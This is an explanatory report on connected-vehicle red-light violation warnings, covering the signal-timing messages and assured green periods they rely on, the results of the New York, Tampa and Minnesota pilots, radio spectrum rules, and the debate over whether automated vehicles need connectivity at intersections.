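RLVW needs equipment only in the violator's vehicle and at the signal. IMA needs a radio in both vehicles, because the vehicle at risk detects the violator from the violator's broadcasts. While few cars have radios, this limits IMA much more than RLVW. If one car in five is equipped, and violators are as likely as anyone else to have the equipment, RLVW can reach 20 percent of violators at equipped signals, but IMA works in only 4 percent of encounters because both cars must be equipped.

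If a roadside sensor detects the violator, only the car on the cross street needs a radio. The intersection can then warn any equipped car there, which is again 20 percent of those at risk. If an intersection had both RLVW and such a sensor, at least one of the two drivers could get a warning in 36 percent of encounters. However, the sensor costs money at every intersection, whereas IMA needs no roadside equipment.

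When someone runs a red light, the driver on the cross street often has little reason to expect it. FHWA cites research in which the median crash caused by a red-light violation happened about nine seconds after the light turned red. The researchers suggest that most of these crashes happen after the queue on the cross street has cleared, so the driver there may be approaching at full speed on a light that is already green.

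Such a driver needs her warning early, when the danger is hardest to confirm. Suppose she and the violator are both travelling at 45 mph and will reach the conflict zone at the same time. She needs a warning at least 235 feet from the zone to stop short of it after a one-second reaction. The violator is also 235 feet away at that moment, and can still stop at his stop line, 30 feet before the zone, by braking at less than 11 feet per second squared. IMA cannot yet distinguish him from an ordinary driver who is about to brake for a red light.

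Intersection Movement Assist (IMA) can't distinguish a driver who will run a red light from one who brakes late. At signals, it therefore has to give more false alarms or wait until the driver at risk can only brake very hard. Knowing the state of the lights would help IMA ignore cross traffic that has a green, but it still couldn't tell violators from late brakers.

The violator's vehicle has better information, including whether its driver has touched the brake. In CVRIA's design, a vehicle that detects its own unsafe entry into the intersection also notifies the infrastructure and other vehicles. This could warn people on the cross street without a roadside sensor, but it again depends on the violator's vehicle having a radio.

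Researchers have also tested warning the potential victim through the traffic light, in a driving simulator and on a test track. One version showed yellow for half a second and then red, and another went straight from green to red with flashing red lights. Neither driver needs any equipment, but the intersection must still detect the violator. A sudden red also affects everyone else on the cross street, so a false alarm could cause a rear-end crash.

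### When nobody knows the end of green

Step 4 of the warning assumes that the end time of the green is known in advance. At an actuated signal, it may not be known until a moment before, because another car could extend the green.

When the time of a signal change is uncertain, SPaT messages give an earliest and a latest time for it. Suppose the green could end anywhere between 2 and 20 seconds from now, followed by a 4.3-second yellow. A driver who will reach the stop line in 8 seconds could arrive on green, yellow or red, and she can't tell which from the message.

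Statistical estimates can narrow the range of possible times remaining in a signal phase. In *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages*, Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) developed methods to predict this time at a partly actuated signal in Montgomery County, Maryland. Predictions were much more accurate when they used the signal's current state than when they used only past cycles. But the predicted time could go up as well as down, so a driver with a countdown might see it jump from five seconds to nine.

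Ibrahim and colleagues also found that no single estimate of when the signals will change suits everyone, because drivers weigh errors differently. A driver approaching a green light is in more danger if the green ends sooner than predicted, but an estimate that is too early might prompt a driver waiting at red on the cross street to set off before her light turns green.

Once the yellow appears, the start of the red is certain because the yellow has a fixed length. At 45 mph, a driver who will enter on red is more than 284 feet from the stop line when a 4.3-second yellow begins. Her critical stopping distance is 235 feet, so the system has at least 0.7 seconds to warn her, even without any information about when the green would end. At higher speeds this margin disappears. At 60 mph with the same yellow, she needs 389 feet to stop but covers only 378 before the red, so she has to know slightly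 before the yellow that the green is ending.

CAMP nevertheless asks for much more notice, which it calls preview time. At 45 mph, the signal must fix the end of its green 1.82 seconds in advance, which is the 6.13 seconds the car takes to stop minus the yellow. This overstates what a basic warning needs, since a driver who doesn't brake covers the stopping distance in only 3.6 seconds. Preview time is more useful for the stricter version of RLVW. For a driver to be able either to stop or to clear a 40-metre intersection before the red, the signal must fix the end of its green about 1.2 seconds in advance.

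### The assured green period

In its volume on SPaT messages, SAE International's draft standard *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026) sets out a two-part method for actuated signals to provide this certainty.

Once the controller has set the assured green end time, it broadcasts that value as both the earliest and the latest time the green can end. After that, only an equipment failure or signal preemption, which interrupts normal operation for a train or an emergency vehicle, can change it.

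The assured green period is a short extension of the green light for an equipped car that is getting too close to the intersection to stop. The car sends its position and speed to the controller in a basic safety message, and the controller calculates when the car will reach the last point at which it can stop. If the light is still green at that moment and the controller hasn't yet fixed when the green will end, it guarantees enough further green for the car to get through. It does not extend the green beyond its maximum.

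The length of the extension is

*AGP* = *t*<sub>stop</sub> + *t*<sub>clear</sub> + *t*<sub>buffer</sub> − *Y*,

where *t*<sub>stop</sub> is the time to drive through the stopping distance at the design speed, *t*<sub>clear</sub> is the time to cross the intersection, *t*<sub>buffer</sub> is a small allowance for radio delay and *Y* is the yellow. For a 20-foot car crossing an 80-foot street at 45 mph, this gives 4.3 + 1.5 + 0.15 − 4.3, or about 1.7 seconds.

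The stopping time and the yellow come from the same formula, so they cancel out when the yellow is correctly timed. The assured green period is then the time needed to cross the intersection plus the allowance, which gives equipped cars time to clear the intersection before the red. A red clearance interval already covers some of the same risk.

A single extension delays the cross street by less than two seconds. But if equipped cars arrive less than 1.7 seconds apart, each one extends the green again before the previous extension ends, and the green can continue to its maximum. Ordinary detectors extend greens in much the same way, so the added delay will be smallest at signals that already have detectors well back from the stop line.

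Simulations do not clearly show how assured green periods affect delay. USDOT's *Lab-Test Results Showed that Vision-Based Red Light Violation Warning Application* (2024) summarises a laboratory simulation of one intersection in which these periods increased delay and the number of stops but sharply reduced red-light running.

Arafat, Sadeghvaziri and Javid (2025) simulated two neighbouring signals in *Performance evaluation of red-light violation warning application with traffic signal actuation*. When every car was connected and the signals' greens started together, assured green periods raised the average approach delay from 36.4 to 38.9 seconds. When the second green started 11 seconds after the first, to suit the travel time between the signals, they lowered the delay from 36.1 to 31.6 seconds.

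These differences can't be attributed to the extensions. With no connected cars, nothing should trigger an assured green period, so the results with and without it should match. But when the greens started together, the delay was 31.8 seconds without assured green periods and 37.3 seconds with them, so some other setting must have differed between the simulations.

### Advising how hard to brake

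A sudden alert can startle a driver into braking harder than necessary. In *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations*, He, Zamanpour and colleagues (2024) propose a display that shows how hard to brake and changes as the car approaches the intersection. They designed it for individual drivers and traffic conditions, and tested it in simulation and at a high-speed intersection in Scott County, Minnesota.

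The algorithm first predicts traffic over the next 500 metres for the next ten seconds, and repeats the prediction five times a second. It then estimates where the driver's car and the one in front will be when the light turns red. A simple warning is based on the car holding its present speed, so it can't allow for a slow vehicle ahead that will make the driver miss the green.

If the car is going to miss the green, the algorithm looks for the smoothest way to stop. It chooses the braking pattern over the next ten seconds that minimises the total of

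*w*₁*a*² + *w*₂*j*² + *w*₃(*v* − *v*<sub>ref</sub>)².

Here *a* is acceleration, *j* is jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), *v* is speed and *v*<sub>ref</sub> is a target speed that falls gradually to zero before the line. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set the importance of each term. The plan must stop the car before the line. If there is a car in front, the plan must also keep a gap of at least 2.5 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds.

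The algorithm makes a new plan every second and turns it into a number up to 100. The driver sees a circle that grows with the number and is green below 10, yellow from 10 to 60 and red above 60. He and colleagues assume that a driver shown the number *u* brakes at *u* ÷ 20 metres per second squared, so the circle turns red when the driver needs to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared.

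As a simplified example of how the advice escalates, suppose the number reflected only the steady braking needed to stop at the line. At 45 mph and 150 metres away, a driver would need to brake at 1.35 metres per second squared, so the number would be 27 and the circle yellow. If she ignored the advice for three seconds, she would be 90 metres away and the number would be 45. Two seconds later, the number would be 82 and the circle red.

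This approach gives gradually increasing advice instead of a warning at a single chosen moment, which should reduce sudden braking. In simulation it cut the car's peak braking by up to 72 percent compared with no guidance. But unless stated otherwise, the simulated driver followed the advice exactly, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Nobody knows whether people can judge braking from the size of a circle, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their driver model is simplified.

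The display's colours could also confuse drivers. If the traffic light is red but will turn green before the car arrives, the display may show green to mean that the driver can carry on normally, and she might think the traffic light itself is green. The algorithm also requires the time at which the red will begin, so it has the same problem at actuated signals as any other warning.

### Position, maps, delay and trust

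Even if its logic is sound, a warning system will fail if it matches the car to the wrong light. Maile and colleagues measured an initial positioning error of about 5 metres in their test vehicles. A typical lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so an error that large could place a car going straight in the left-turn lane. If that lane had a red arrow, the driver would get a warning while facing a green light.

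The intersection broadcast satellite-positioning corrections to reduce the error in the car's estimated position. After the car had received four corrections, the error fell to about half a metre. At one correction a second, this takes about four seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 264 feet (80 metres). The radios reached 300 metres, so the car had time to correct its position well before a warning was due. Tall buildings make accurate positioning harder because they block and reflect satellite signals.

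CAMP requires the map points that mark each lane to be accurate to 0.2 metres and to extend ten seconds' drive back from the stop line. On a 45 mph road where nobody has measured speeds, engineers would use 52 mph, which makes the mapped stretch about 760 feet long. If a city later repaints a through lane as a turn lane, the map becomes wrong, and vehicles will match cars in that lane to the wrong light until someone updates the MAP message.

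Messages also have to arrive promptly. CAMP asked for SPaT messages to reflect a change of light within 0.1 seconds, while SAE International's 2026 draft allows 0.175 seconds before broadcast. A car at 45 mph travels less than 12 feet in 0.175 seconds. The delay hardly matters if an earlier message included the time of the change, but it reduces the margin when a light changes unexpectedly.

Losing some messages is less serious, because the intersection repeats them ten times a second. In the CICAS-V tests, the radios lost fewer than 70 percent of messages at 300 metres. Even with 70 percent lost, a car travelling at 45 mph would receive one about every 22 feet.

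Vehicles must also be able to reject forged messages, since a false red-light message could make a driver brake hard on a clear road. CAMP requires the intersection to attach a digital signature to every message. The vehicle checks the signature and ignores any sender whose certificate has been revoked. A valid signature shows that the message came from an authorised source, but not that it is correct, because an intersection with a faulty map or a wrongly connected controller would still sign its messages.

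### From CICAS-V to the current standards

Current designs go back to CICAS-V, a project that Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and the U.S. Department of Transportation began in May 2006. Its engineers built a signal-timing message, a small intersection map, positioning corrections and a warning algorithm in the car. These basic elements are still in use. The engineers tested them at intersections in California and Michigan. The technical work ended in August 2008, and the department decided not to run the planned field trial.

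In 2017 the SPaT Challenge asked state and local agencies to start broadcasting signal timings. According to the main volume of SAE International's connected-intersections guide, early installations showed that following the existing standards was not enough. The standards left many options open, and agencies chose differently, so a car built to use one city's messages might not be able to use another's.

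Four bodies representing carmakers, state highway officials, traffic engineers and equipment manufacturers wrote the guide, known as CTI 4501, to settle those choices. A draft appeared in 2021. Work on version 2 began in September 2022, and its concept of operations dates from November 2023, according to ITE's *Connected Intersection (CI) Phase 2*.

The 2025 simulation by Arafat and colleagues used the 2021 draft's design for the assured green period. They allowed half a second for the controller to detect an approaching car. The 2026 draft allows 1.3 seconds, nearly all of it for detection. At 45 mph, the change lengthens the detection zone from 33 feet to 86.

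Version 2 is meant to replace version 1.01. SAE International issued drafts of the main volume and the volume on SPaT messages in January 2026, and of the volume on testing and validation in February. These drafts were unapproved when they appeared, so agencies could not yet use them to certify equipment. Other volumes cover maps and security. A separate standard, SAE J3305, covers the assured green period. Iteris' *SAE J2945/B Signal Intersection Applications* describes another separate standard, which covers how applications should use SPaT and MAP messages.

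The guide prioritises RLVW so that carmakers can begin installing it in production vehicles. It supports other applications where they can use the same equipment and messages without significant extra work. This approach favours warnings that depend mainly on the state of the lights. Protecting a pedestrian from a turning car also requires a detector at the crosswalk, because the guide's core messages cannot include a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

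## What trials of the warnings found and how far they are deployed

Three pilots tested connected-vehicle warnings on public roads with a combined $45 million in federal funding. The largest, in New York City, fitted radios to 3,000 vehicles, compared with about 1,000 in Tampa, Florida, and 325 along a Wyoming highway, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). Talas, Opie and colleagues (2021), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3*, evaluated the New York pilot for the city's transportation department, which had also run the pilot.

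### How New York set up the comparison

Nearly all the vehicles belonged to city agencies. A little over half were cars and SUVs, and about a third were pickups and other trucks. The original plan was for 10,000 vehicles, but taxis and the delivery company UPS dropped out, according to Zmud, Petrella and colleagues (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation Stakeholder Acceptance & User Satisfaction*.

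The city also installed about 470 roadside units, covering most of the signals on the pilot's streets. Those streets include four Manhattan avenues with 281 signalised intersections and a stretch of Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn with 28. The city has more than 13,000 intersections.

Each vehicle's unit could run in active mode, which gave the driver audible warnings, or in silent mode, which only recorded when it would have given them. Every vehicle started 2021 in silent mode. In late May the team switched most of them to active mode by radio but kept a small control group, with a target of 150 vehicles, silent all year. The control group should also show any change that affected all traffic, such as the one that occurred while the city recovered from the pandemic, so the evaluators could subtract it.

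The comparison was weaker in practice. A fault with security certificates stopped the SPaT broadcasts until late April, which left only one month of silent data for RLVW. Some vehicles didn't switch modes for weeks because they seldom passed a roadside unit. In a typical week, the city's traffic centre received data from about half the fleet.

### What the New York data show

The table separates road results, which cover January to September 2021 except May, from those of a computer model. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their speed and course. The evaluators tracked its 15th percentile, so the figures describe the more dangerous encounters.

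| Warning | Events on the road | Effect on the road | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVW | 2,073 | 152 fewer likely violations per 1,000 alerts; braking 0.137 m/s² harder | Time to collision up 1.22 s |
| IMA | 2,666, including 29 close encounters | Time to collision up 2.95 s | Not simulated |
| Pedestrian in crosswalk | 20 | No comparison possible | Time to collision up 1.80 s |
| Car turning right in front of a bus | 1 | No comparison possible | No warnings triggered |

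Exact locations were left out of the data under privacy rules, so the evaluators couldn't easily tell whether a car had crossed the line on red. They counted a likely violation whenever a car's speed stayed above 0.1 mph after the alert. A driver who slowed to 5 mph and rolled through after the light turned green would count as a violator. Such errors affect both silent and active alerts, so they probably distort the size of the effect more than its direction. The 95 percent confidence interval is 88 to 216 fewer violations per 1,000 alerts.

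The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, analysed the pilot separately. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke, Simek and Rafferty, 2022) reports that Volpe found a violation rate 41 percent lower with active alerts than with silent ones. That would match the city's figure if about 370 in every 1,000 silent alerts led to a violation. But the two analyses differ on reaction times. Volpe found that drivers braked 0.4 seconds sooner with active alerts, whereas Talas and colleagues found a difference of only 0.08 seconds, which could be due to chance.

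Volpe had too few silent alerts to compare the same vehicles before and after the switch, so it pooled silent alerts from both periods and both groups of vehicles and compared them with all the active ones. This made the sample larger, but Volpe could no longer use the control group to separate the effect of the alerts from differences in season or department. Silent alerts came disproportionately from the spring or from control vehicles, which the team had picked mainly from one department.

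USDOT summarises the result as a 41 percent reduction in red-light running. The figure covers only cases where an equipped car's software predicted a violation, a tiny part of the city's red-light running.

The IMA result rests on only 29 encounters, which the evaluators divided between two periods and two groups of vehicles. That leaves about seven in each combination, and the 15th percentile of seven values depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two. IMA also worked anywhere that two equipped vehicles met, and Talas and colleagues note that it usually applies at junctions with stop signs or no control. The result is therefore very weak evidence that IMA protects a driver from a red-light violator.

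All 20 pedestrian warnings went to vehicles in active mode, so there were no silent warnings to compare them with. The drivers slowed every time, but only two braked harder than 2 metres per second squared. Many may have already seen the pedestrian. The simulated improvement is what the warning could achieve if drivers respond as the model assumes.

USDOT's *Local Validation and Evaluation of Pedestrian Detection Using Thermal Imaging Technology* (2022) reports that the accuracy of the infrared cameras that detected pedestrians varied by location and could fall in complex traffic. The cameras needed pedestrians to have a main direction of walking, but New Yorkers often cross at an angle.

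New York also tried sending signal information to pedestrians. Twenty-four blind or partially sighted people, accompanied by researchers, used a phone app to cross at quiet intersections. Most felt safer with it, but 75 percent had at least one problem with location accuracy.

### Why harder braking is weak evidence

At the city's 25 mph speed limit, a driver who brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 20.8 metres. Braking 0.137 metres per second squared harder throughout shortens this to 19.9 metres. The confidence interval for the extra braking, 0.020 to 0.254, corresponds to a reduction of 14 centimetres to 1.6 metres.

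An average could hide a more useful effect, though. If 19 drivers in 20 braked exactly as they would have anyway, and the twentieth, who hadn't noticed the light, braked 2.7 metres per second squared harder, the average would rise by about 0.137, but the warning might have prevented a serious crash. The average could rise by the same amount if everybody pressed the pedal slightly harder and nobody's decision changed.

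Preventing a violation does not usually prevent a crash. The pilot didn't record the movements of unequipped cross traffic, so the evaluators couldn't tell how often a warned driver had been about to hit somebody.

### False alarms and lost positions

Evidence on false alarms is indirect. Before analysing the forward-collision warnings, which use the same equipment, Talas and colleagues discarded events in which the other vehicle was in a different lane or too far away to matter. Drivers in active mode may well have heard some of those alerts. The published effects exclude these events, so they are probably more favourable than what drivers experienced.

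In surveys, about 45 percent of drivers were concerned about distraction and about 40 percent about false alerts, according to USDOT's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022). Of the 161 who answered the last survey, 41 percent called the alerts not at all helpful and only 9 percent very or extremely helpful. The survey couldn't separate drivers whose vehicles gave alerts from those whose vehicles stayed silent. Speeding alerts, which sounded at any speed above the limit, probably influenced these opinions more than the rarer intersection warnings.

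Satellite positioning was unreliable among Manhattan's tall buildings. USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Setting* (2022) describes a test vehicle that circled one block several times and appeared to take a different path each time. The suppliers combined satellite positions with radio-measured distances from the roadside units, motion sensors and map matching. To check the result, the team taped laser pointers to a few vehicles and marked the pavement with chalk, so that a driver could return to exactly the same spot at the stop line and compare the recorded positions.

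This made the system usable but added maintenance. One participant told Zmud and colleagues that new scaffolding in front of a roadside unit could break a method that had worked the day before. Participants said IMA and the pedestrian applications had particular trouble with position.

### No measured effect on crashes

In the New York pilot, the evaluators could not determine whether the warnings prevented crashes because, for privacy reasons, they could not link police crash records to the equipped vehicles. They found that rear-end crashes without injuries fell by 9.4 percent across the city, after allowing for traffic volume. But 3,000 equipped vehicles can't have caused a drop of that size among all the city's traffic, and Talas and colleagues attribute it to everything that changed in the city at the time.

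Linked records would hardly have helped, because even a perfect warning would have prevented too few crashes to show in the totals. The 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2023 were nearly 4 percent of the roughly 290 million registered in the United States. At that rate, 3,000 vehicles would have about 38 crashes in the four months of active data that the evaluators used, about nine of them at signals. If a quarter of those nine involved red-light running, as in Michigan, only two or three would be red-light crashes, most of them probably at intersections without a roadside unit.

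The numbers were smaller still in Tampa, where a pilot gave drivers 19 red-light violation warnings, according to Automotive Fleet's *Tampa Pilot Project Proves Safety Value of Connected Vehicle Technologies* (2022). The article also credits the project with preventing 21 potential pedestrian crashes, but nobody can know how many of those encounters would have ended in a crash without a warning.

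### One car in Minnesota

University of Minnesota researchers road-tested the advisory system that shows drivers how hard to brake in Scott County, using one equipped intersection and one equipped car, with the advice shown on a laptop screen (Minnesota Transportation Research, *Developing Technology to Prevent Vehicles from Running Red Lights*, 2025). They demonstrated the system to the project's advisory panel in May 2024 (Minnesota Transportation Research, *Introducing a New Red-Light Running Warning System*, 2024).

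The road tests showed that the equipment could produce advice in real time. But they used only one car, so they couldn't test whether ordinary drivers would follow that advice, let alone whether it would reduce crashes.

USDOT's *Simulation and Real-World Testing of a Red Light Running Warning System* (2025) reports a projection that the system could prevent about 7,700 crashes a year if 640 intersections around Minneapolis and Saint Paul had it and 10 percent of vehicles were connected. The projected saving is $184 million, against a cost of $66 million.

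This projection is not believable. It amounts to 12 crashes prevented per intersection per year. The projected total is nearly a third of all crashes police recorded in 2023 inside signalised intersections in Michigan, a much more populous state. The projected reductions are at least 20 percent for crashes related to speeding and distraction, and 50 percent for those related to improper merging or turning. But if one vehicle in ten is connected, nine in ten of the drivers at fault would get no warning.

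At the study's value of about $24,000 per crash, the system would have to prevent around 2,800 crashes to cover its cost. The University of Minnesota's *A novel Red Light Running Warning System using connected v2i technology* lists a second phase, running from August 2025 to August 2027, that will test drivers on public roads.

### Assured green in simulation

In the 2025 study of assured green periods, which was done entirely in simulation, Arafat and colleagues found 75 percent fewer red-light-running events with the system at two neighbouring signals. An assured green keeps the light green for a late car, so it can reduce violations even if drivers don't change their behaviour.

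That helps drivers caught by the change of lights, but the same percentage wouldn't apply to crashes, because most right-angle crashes happen well into the red, after an extension of a second or two would have ended.

Arafat and colleagues also found that 36 percent more vehicles got through the second signal on green when it turned green 11 seconds after the first than when both turned green together. Both versions had assured green periods, so the gain shows the value of coordinating the signals, not of the assured green periods. The result is based on 43 signal cycles, which is less than two hours of traffic even at 150 seconds per cycle.

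### How many encounters the warnings can cover

Assume that a share *p* of vehicles has radios and that these vehicles are spread at random among drivers. Vehicle-to-vehicle warnings such as IMA can then cover *p* × *p* of encounters, because both vehicles need a radio. Warnings from an equipped signal can cover *p*. If only a share *q* of signals has the equipment, and traffic is spread evenly across all signals, that coverage falls to *p* × *q*.

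| Vehicles with radios | Vehicle to vehicle | Signal to vehicle, all signals equipped | Signal to vehicle, half of signals equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The share of vehicles and signals with the equipment limits the benefit. If 10 percent of vehicles and every signal had it, and active warnings reduced violations by Volpe's 41 percent, total violations would fall by about 4 percent. If 10 percent of vehicles had IMA, 99 percent of dangerous encounters would occur without a warning.

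New York's fleet was far below either level. If two million vehicles used the city's streets (a round figure for illustration), the fleet's 3,000 would be 0.15 percent of them, and only one encounter in about 440,000 would involve two equipped vehicles. The pilot did better than this formula predicts because city vehicles share garages and routes, and Talas and colleagues saw vehicle-to-vehicle alerts concentrated around such places. A national rollout could do worse than the formula predicts if radios came mainly in new cars and older cars caused more than their share of violations.

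In the early years, roadside units at busy intersections would achieve the most, because each one reaches more of the equipped cars.

### What installation costs

The federal government awarded New York $25 million, which paid for design and testing as well as equipment, so dividing it by the number of radios would overstate the price of each. The Minnesota estimate is about $104,000 per intersection, at least twice the Berkeley researchers' estimate of $25,000 to $50,000, but the Minnesota figure also includes the units in vehicles.

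Much of the expense in New York came from making the equipment work. People involved in the pilot told Zmud and colleagues that the technology was not ready to deploy, and that the order for roadside units didn't cover all the work needed to get them running. Vehicles also needed new security certificates every week or two, and other vehicles ignored any vehicle that missed an update. Licensing 450 roadside units took 18 months.

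### Radio rules and the position in late 2026

The pilots used dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi for which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set aside the 5.9 GHz band. In December 2020, weeks before New York began its year of measurements, the FCC ruled to phase out DSRC. Wyoming later replaced its radios with cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) devices, which can't communicate with DSRC radios. C-V2X devices use mobile-phone technology but can send messages directly to each other.

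In November 2024 the FCC adopted permanent rules for C-V2X in the upper 30 megahertz of the band and gave DSRC users about two years to stop transmitting. Roadside units from the pilots therefore need new radios by around the end of 2026, or they must shut down. The number of units that cities have installed is a poor guide to how many intersections can send warnings now.

No federal rule requires carmakers to fit the radios. NHTSA proposed one for vehicle-to-vehicle communication but withdrew it in 2023. Balke and colleagues list the lack of a rule among the factors that complicated the pilots. A 2024 plan from the U.S. Department of Transportation set a goal of equipping a quarter of the signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. If that goal were met and one car in ten could receive the messages by then, red-light warnings would reach about 2.5 percent of violators in those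 areas.

Some production cars already receive signal data by another route. Audi has offered a countdown to green in some American cities since 2016, using predictions sent over the mobile network. The countdown helps a driver waiting at a red light, but it isn't a red-light violation warning.

Volkswagen began fitting short-range radios to the Golf in Europe in 2019. The radios use a Wi-Fi-based standard and mainly warn of hazards such as broken-down vehicles. The same year, EU member states rejected a regulation that would have favoured that standard over the cellular one, C-V2X, so European carmakers and road authorities still have to choose between the two. China settled on C-V2X early, so carmakers there know which radio to install. In 2024 the Chinese government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots that combine equipped roads with connected cars.

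## Whether automated vehicles need connectivity at intersections

Few signals and few cars can exchange messages, so automated vehicles on American streets rely almost entirely on their own sensors and maps. Shetty and colleagues argue that this prevents them from driving both safely and at a normal pace. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some crashes happen because a driver lacks information about other road users, not because she drives badly.
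2. Even perfect sensors on the vehicle can't supply that information. They can't see through a truck or tell what another driver will do next.
3. A vehicle could plan for the worst case that its sensors can't rule out, but it would then wait or slow down so often that traffic would suffer.
4. Messages from the roadside or from other vehicles can supply the missing information.
5. Automated vehicles therefore need connectivity to be safe.

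Because the argument already assumes perfect sensors, better cameras alone would not refute it.

### The 94 percent claim

Companies developing automated vehicles have said that their vehicles will eventually eliminate the 94 percent of crashes caused by human error. The figure comes from a 2008 NHTSA report on crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in an estimated 2,046,000 crashes, or 94 percent of the total. The report added that this was not meant to blame the driver for the crash. Grembek and colleagues call the figure misleading.

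The 94 percent includes crashes attributed to drunk or distracted driving, but also those attributed to "inadequate surveillance" and "false assumption of other's actions". Those last two categories might well include a crash in which a driver turns left into the path of a car she couldn't see. An automated vehicle with the same blocked view could make the same mistake. Shetty and colleagues prefer an estimate by Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, that overt errors such as impaired driving and breaking traffic rules cause about half of all crashes.

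Shetty and colleagues are right that 94 percent is not a forecast of what automation will prevent, but the share could be higher than 50 percent. They describe the other half as seemingly unavoidable, although it includes crashes in which the driver could have seen the danger but was looking elsewhere. A vehicle that monitors every direction at once could, without a radio, detect the pedestrians whom drivers turning right on red miss while looking left.

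Shetty and colleagues also cite a study of 3.7 million General Motors vehicles, in which driver-assistance systems reduced the relevant crashes by 3 to 81 percent, depending on the system. They suggest that automated vehicles can't do much better. However, emergency braking acts only in the last moments before a crash, after the driver has chosen the speed and path, whereas an automated vehicle controls both from the start.

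### Getting a better view

A laser scanner on a sedan's roof can see over many vehicles, but not over the average pickup. Shetty and colleagues point out that light pickups make up about 20 percent of the US market. If one vehicle in five is a pickup, a queue of three has a 49 percent chance of containing at least one. Roof sensors therefore reduce blocked views but don't eliminate them.

A vehicle can also edge forward until the oncoming lane is in view, wait for a green arrow or take a route that avoids the turn. Shetty and colleagues reply that edging forward is illegal in most places, although in their example a driver who edged forward could see far enough before reaching the oncoming lane. Waiting is legal but slow. Their figure of 443 seconds is unreliable, but missing a single green can add two minutes.

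The effect on traffic depends on how many vehicles wait. At a junction with 100 left turns an hour and a two-minute cycle, more than three vehicles must turn in each cycle on average. If every vehicle were automated and the view cleared in time for only two to turn per cycle, the queue would grow by 40 vehicles an hour. If only one vehicle in 100 were automated, most drivers would never notice the delay. The objection about traffic flow is therefore much stronger for a future in which most cars drive themselves than for today's small fleets.

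### Planning around hidden road users

A vehicle can also use what it saw before its view was blocked. Suppose the oncoming lane was empty for 50 metres when a truck blocked the view, and the turn takes three seconds. A car at 25 mph covers 34 metres in that time. If the vehicle starts turning within 1.5 seconds of losing the view, it will clear the conflict zone before any car at that speed could reach it. After that, the information is too old to rely on. If the vehicle must also allow for a car at 40 mph, which covers 54 metres in three seconds, it can't start the turn without a new view.

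*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner based on this kind of reasoning. The planner tracks every state a hidden road user could be in, given what the vehicle has and hasn't seen. It evaluates a tree of possible futures, including those in which the vehicle moves forward and sees that nobody is there. The vehicle can therefore start a cautious approach without committing to the whole manoeuvre.

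The planner guarantees that the vehicle avoids a collision, and it is less cautious than one that doesn't account for what the vehicle will learn on the way. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated it in one simulated scenario, which is too little to estimate how much time it would save on real streets. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how fast a hidden car may be going. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding the most dangerous path a hidden vehicle could take.

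Such planners weaken the second and third steps of the argument, because a vehicle with a blocked view usually still has some information. They help least when a standing queue blocks the lane for the whole green and the vehicle can't move to a better position.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The worst-case method that Shetty and colleagues criticise is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposed it: Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. As *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists them, its main rules are:

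- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must do so.

RSS turns such rules into safe distances by assuming limits on what others will do. A safe following distance, for example, assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than a set maximum. The vehicle prepares for the worst behaviour within those limits instead of trying to predict what the other driver will do.

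RSS defines exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between two road users. A vehicle that pulls out carelessly may unknowingly create a dangerous situation before that moment. But pulling out would never be safe if a hidden car could be going at any speed, so RSS makes an exception for dangers that arise only because the other vehicle was going unreasonably fast.

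Shetty and colleagues object that planning for the worst case reduces traffic flow too much. They point out that, taken to the extreme, the safest vehicle would never drive at all. Their main test is a freeway merge. On one stretch of US 101 in California, cars merged at about 25 mph into gaps that averaged 36 metres. An automated vehicle would need 84 metres to be safe even if the car ahead braked to a stop while the car behind sped up, and 46 metres if only the car ahead braked.

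Both results depend on how quickly the driver behind responds. Shetty and colleagues assume 2.5 seconds, a figure road designers use to cover 95 percent of drivers. If the driver reacts in one second, the car behind does not accelerate and all three vehicles travel at the same speed, the safe gap falls to about 25 metres, which is less than the gaps drivers actually used. The merge therefore shows that very cautious assumptions are impractical, but it does not rule out every version of RSS.

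RSS's proponents give a similar answer. Mobileye agrees that unlimited caution would block traffic, and gives the example of a residential road where a child might run out between parked cars. A car that reacts in 0.83 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling below 9 mph, and almost nobody drives that slowly past every parked car. Mobileye wants regulators to decide what risk is reasonable and to set the limits in the formulas accordingly. It says a vehicle that follows RSS should never cause a crash, though others may still hit it, which is a weaker guarantee than the one Shetty and colleagues test for.

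Adjusting the limits doesn't help with the blind left turn, though. An oncoming car at 25 mph is driving normally, so its speed isn't unreasonable under RSS. Yet its driver can't stop in time at anything over 17 mph. A vehicle that follows RSS would have to wait or find a better view, as Shetty and colleagues say. They disagree with Mobileye mainly about whether that delay is acceptable.

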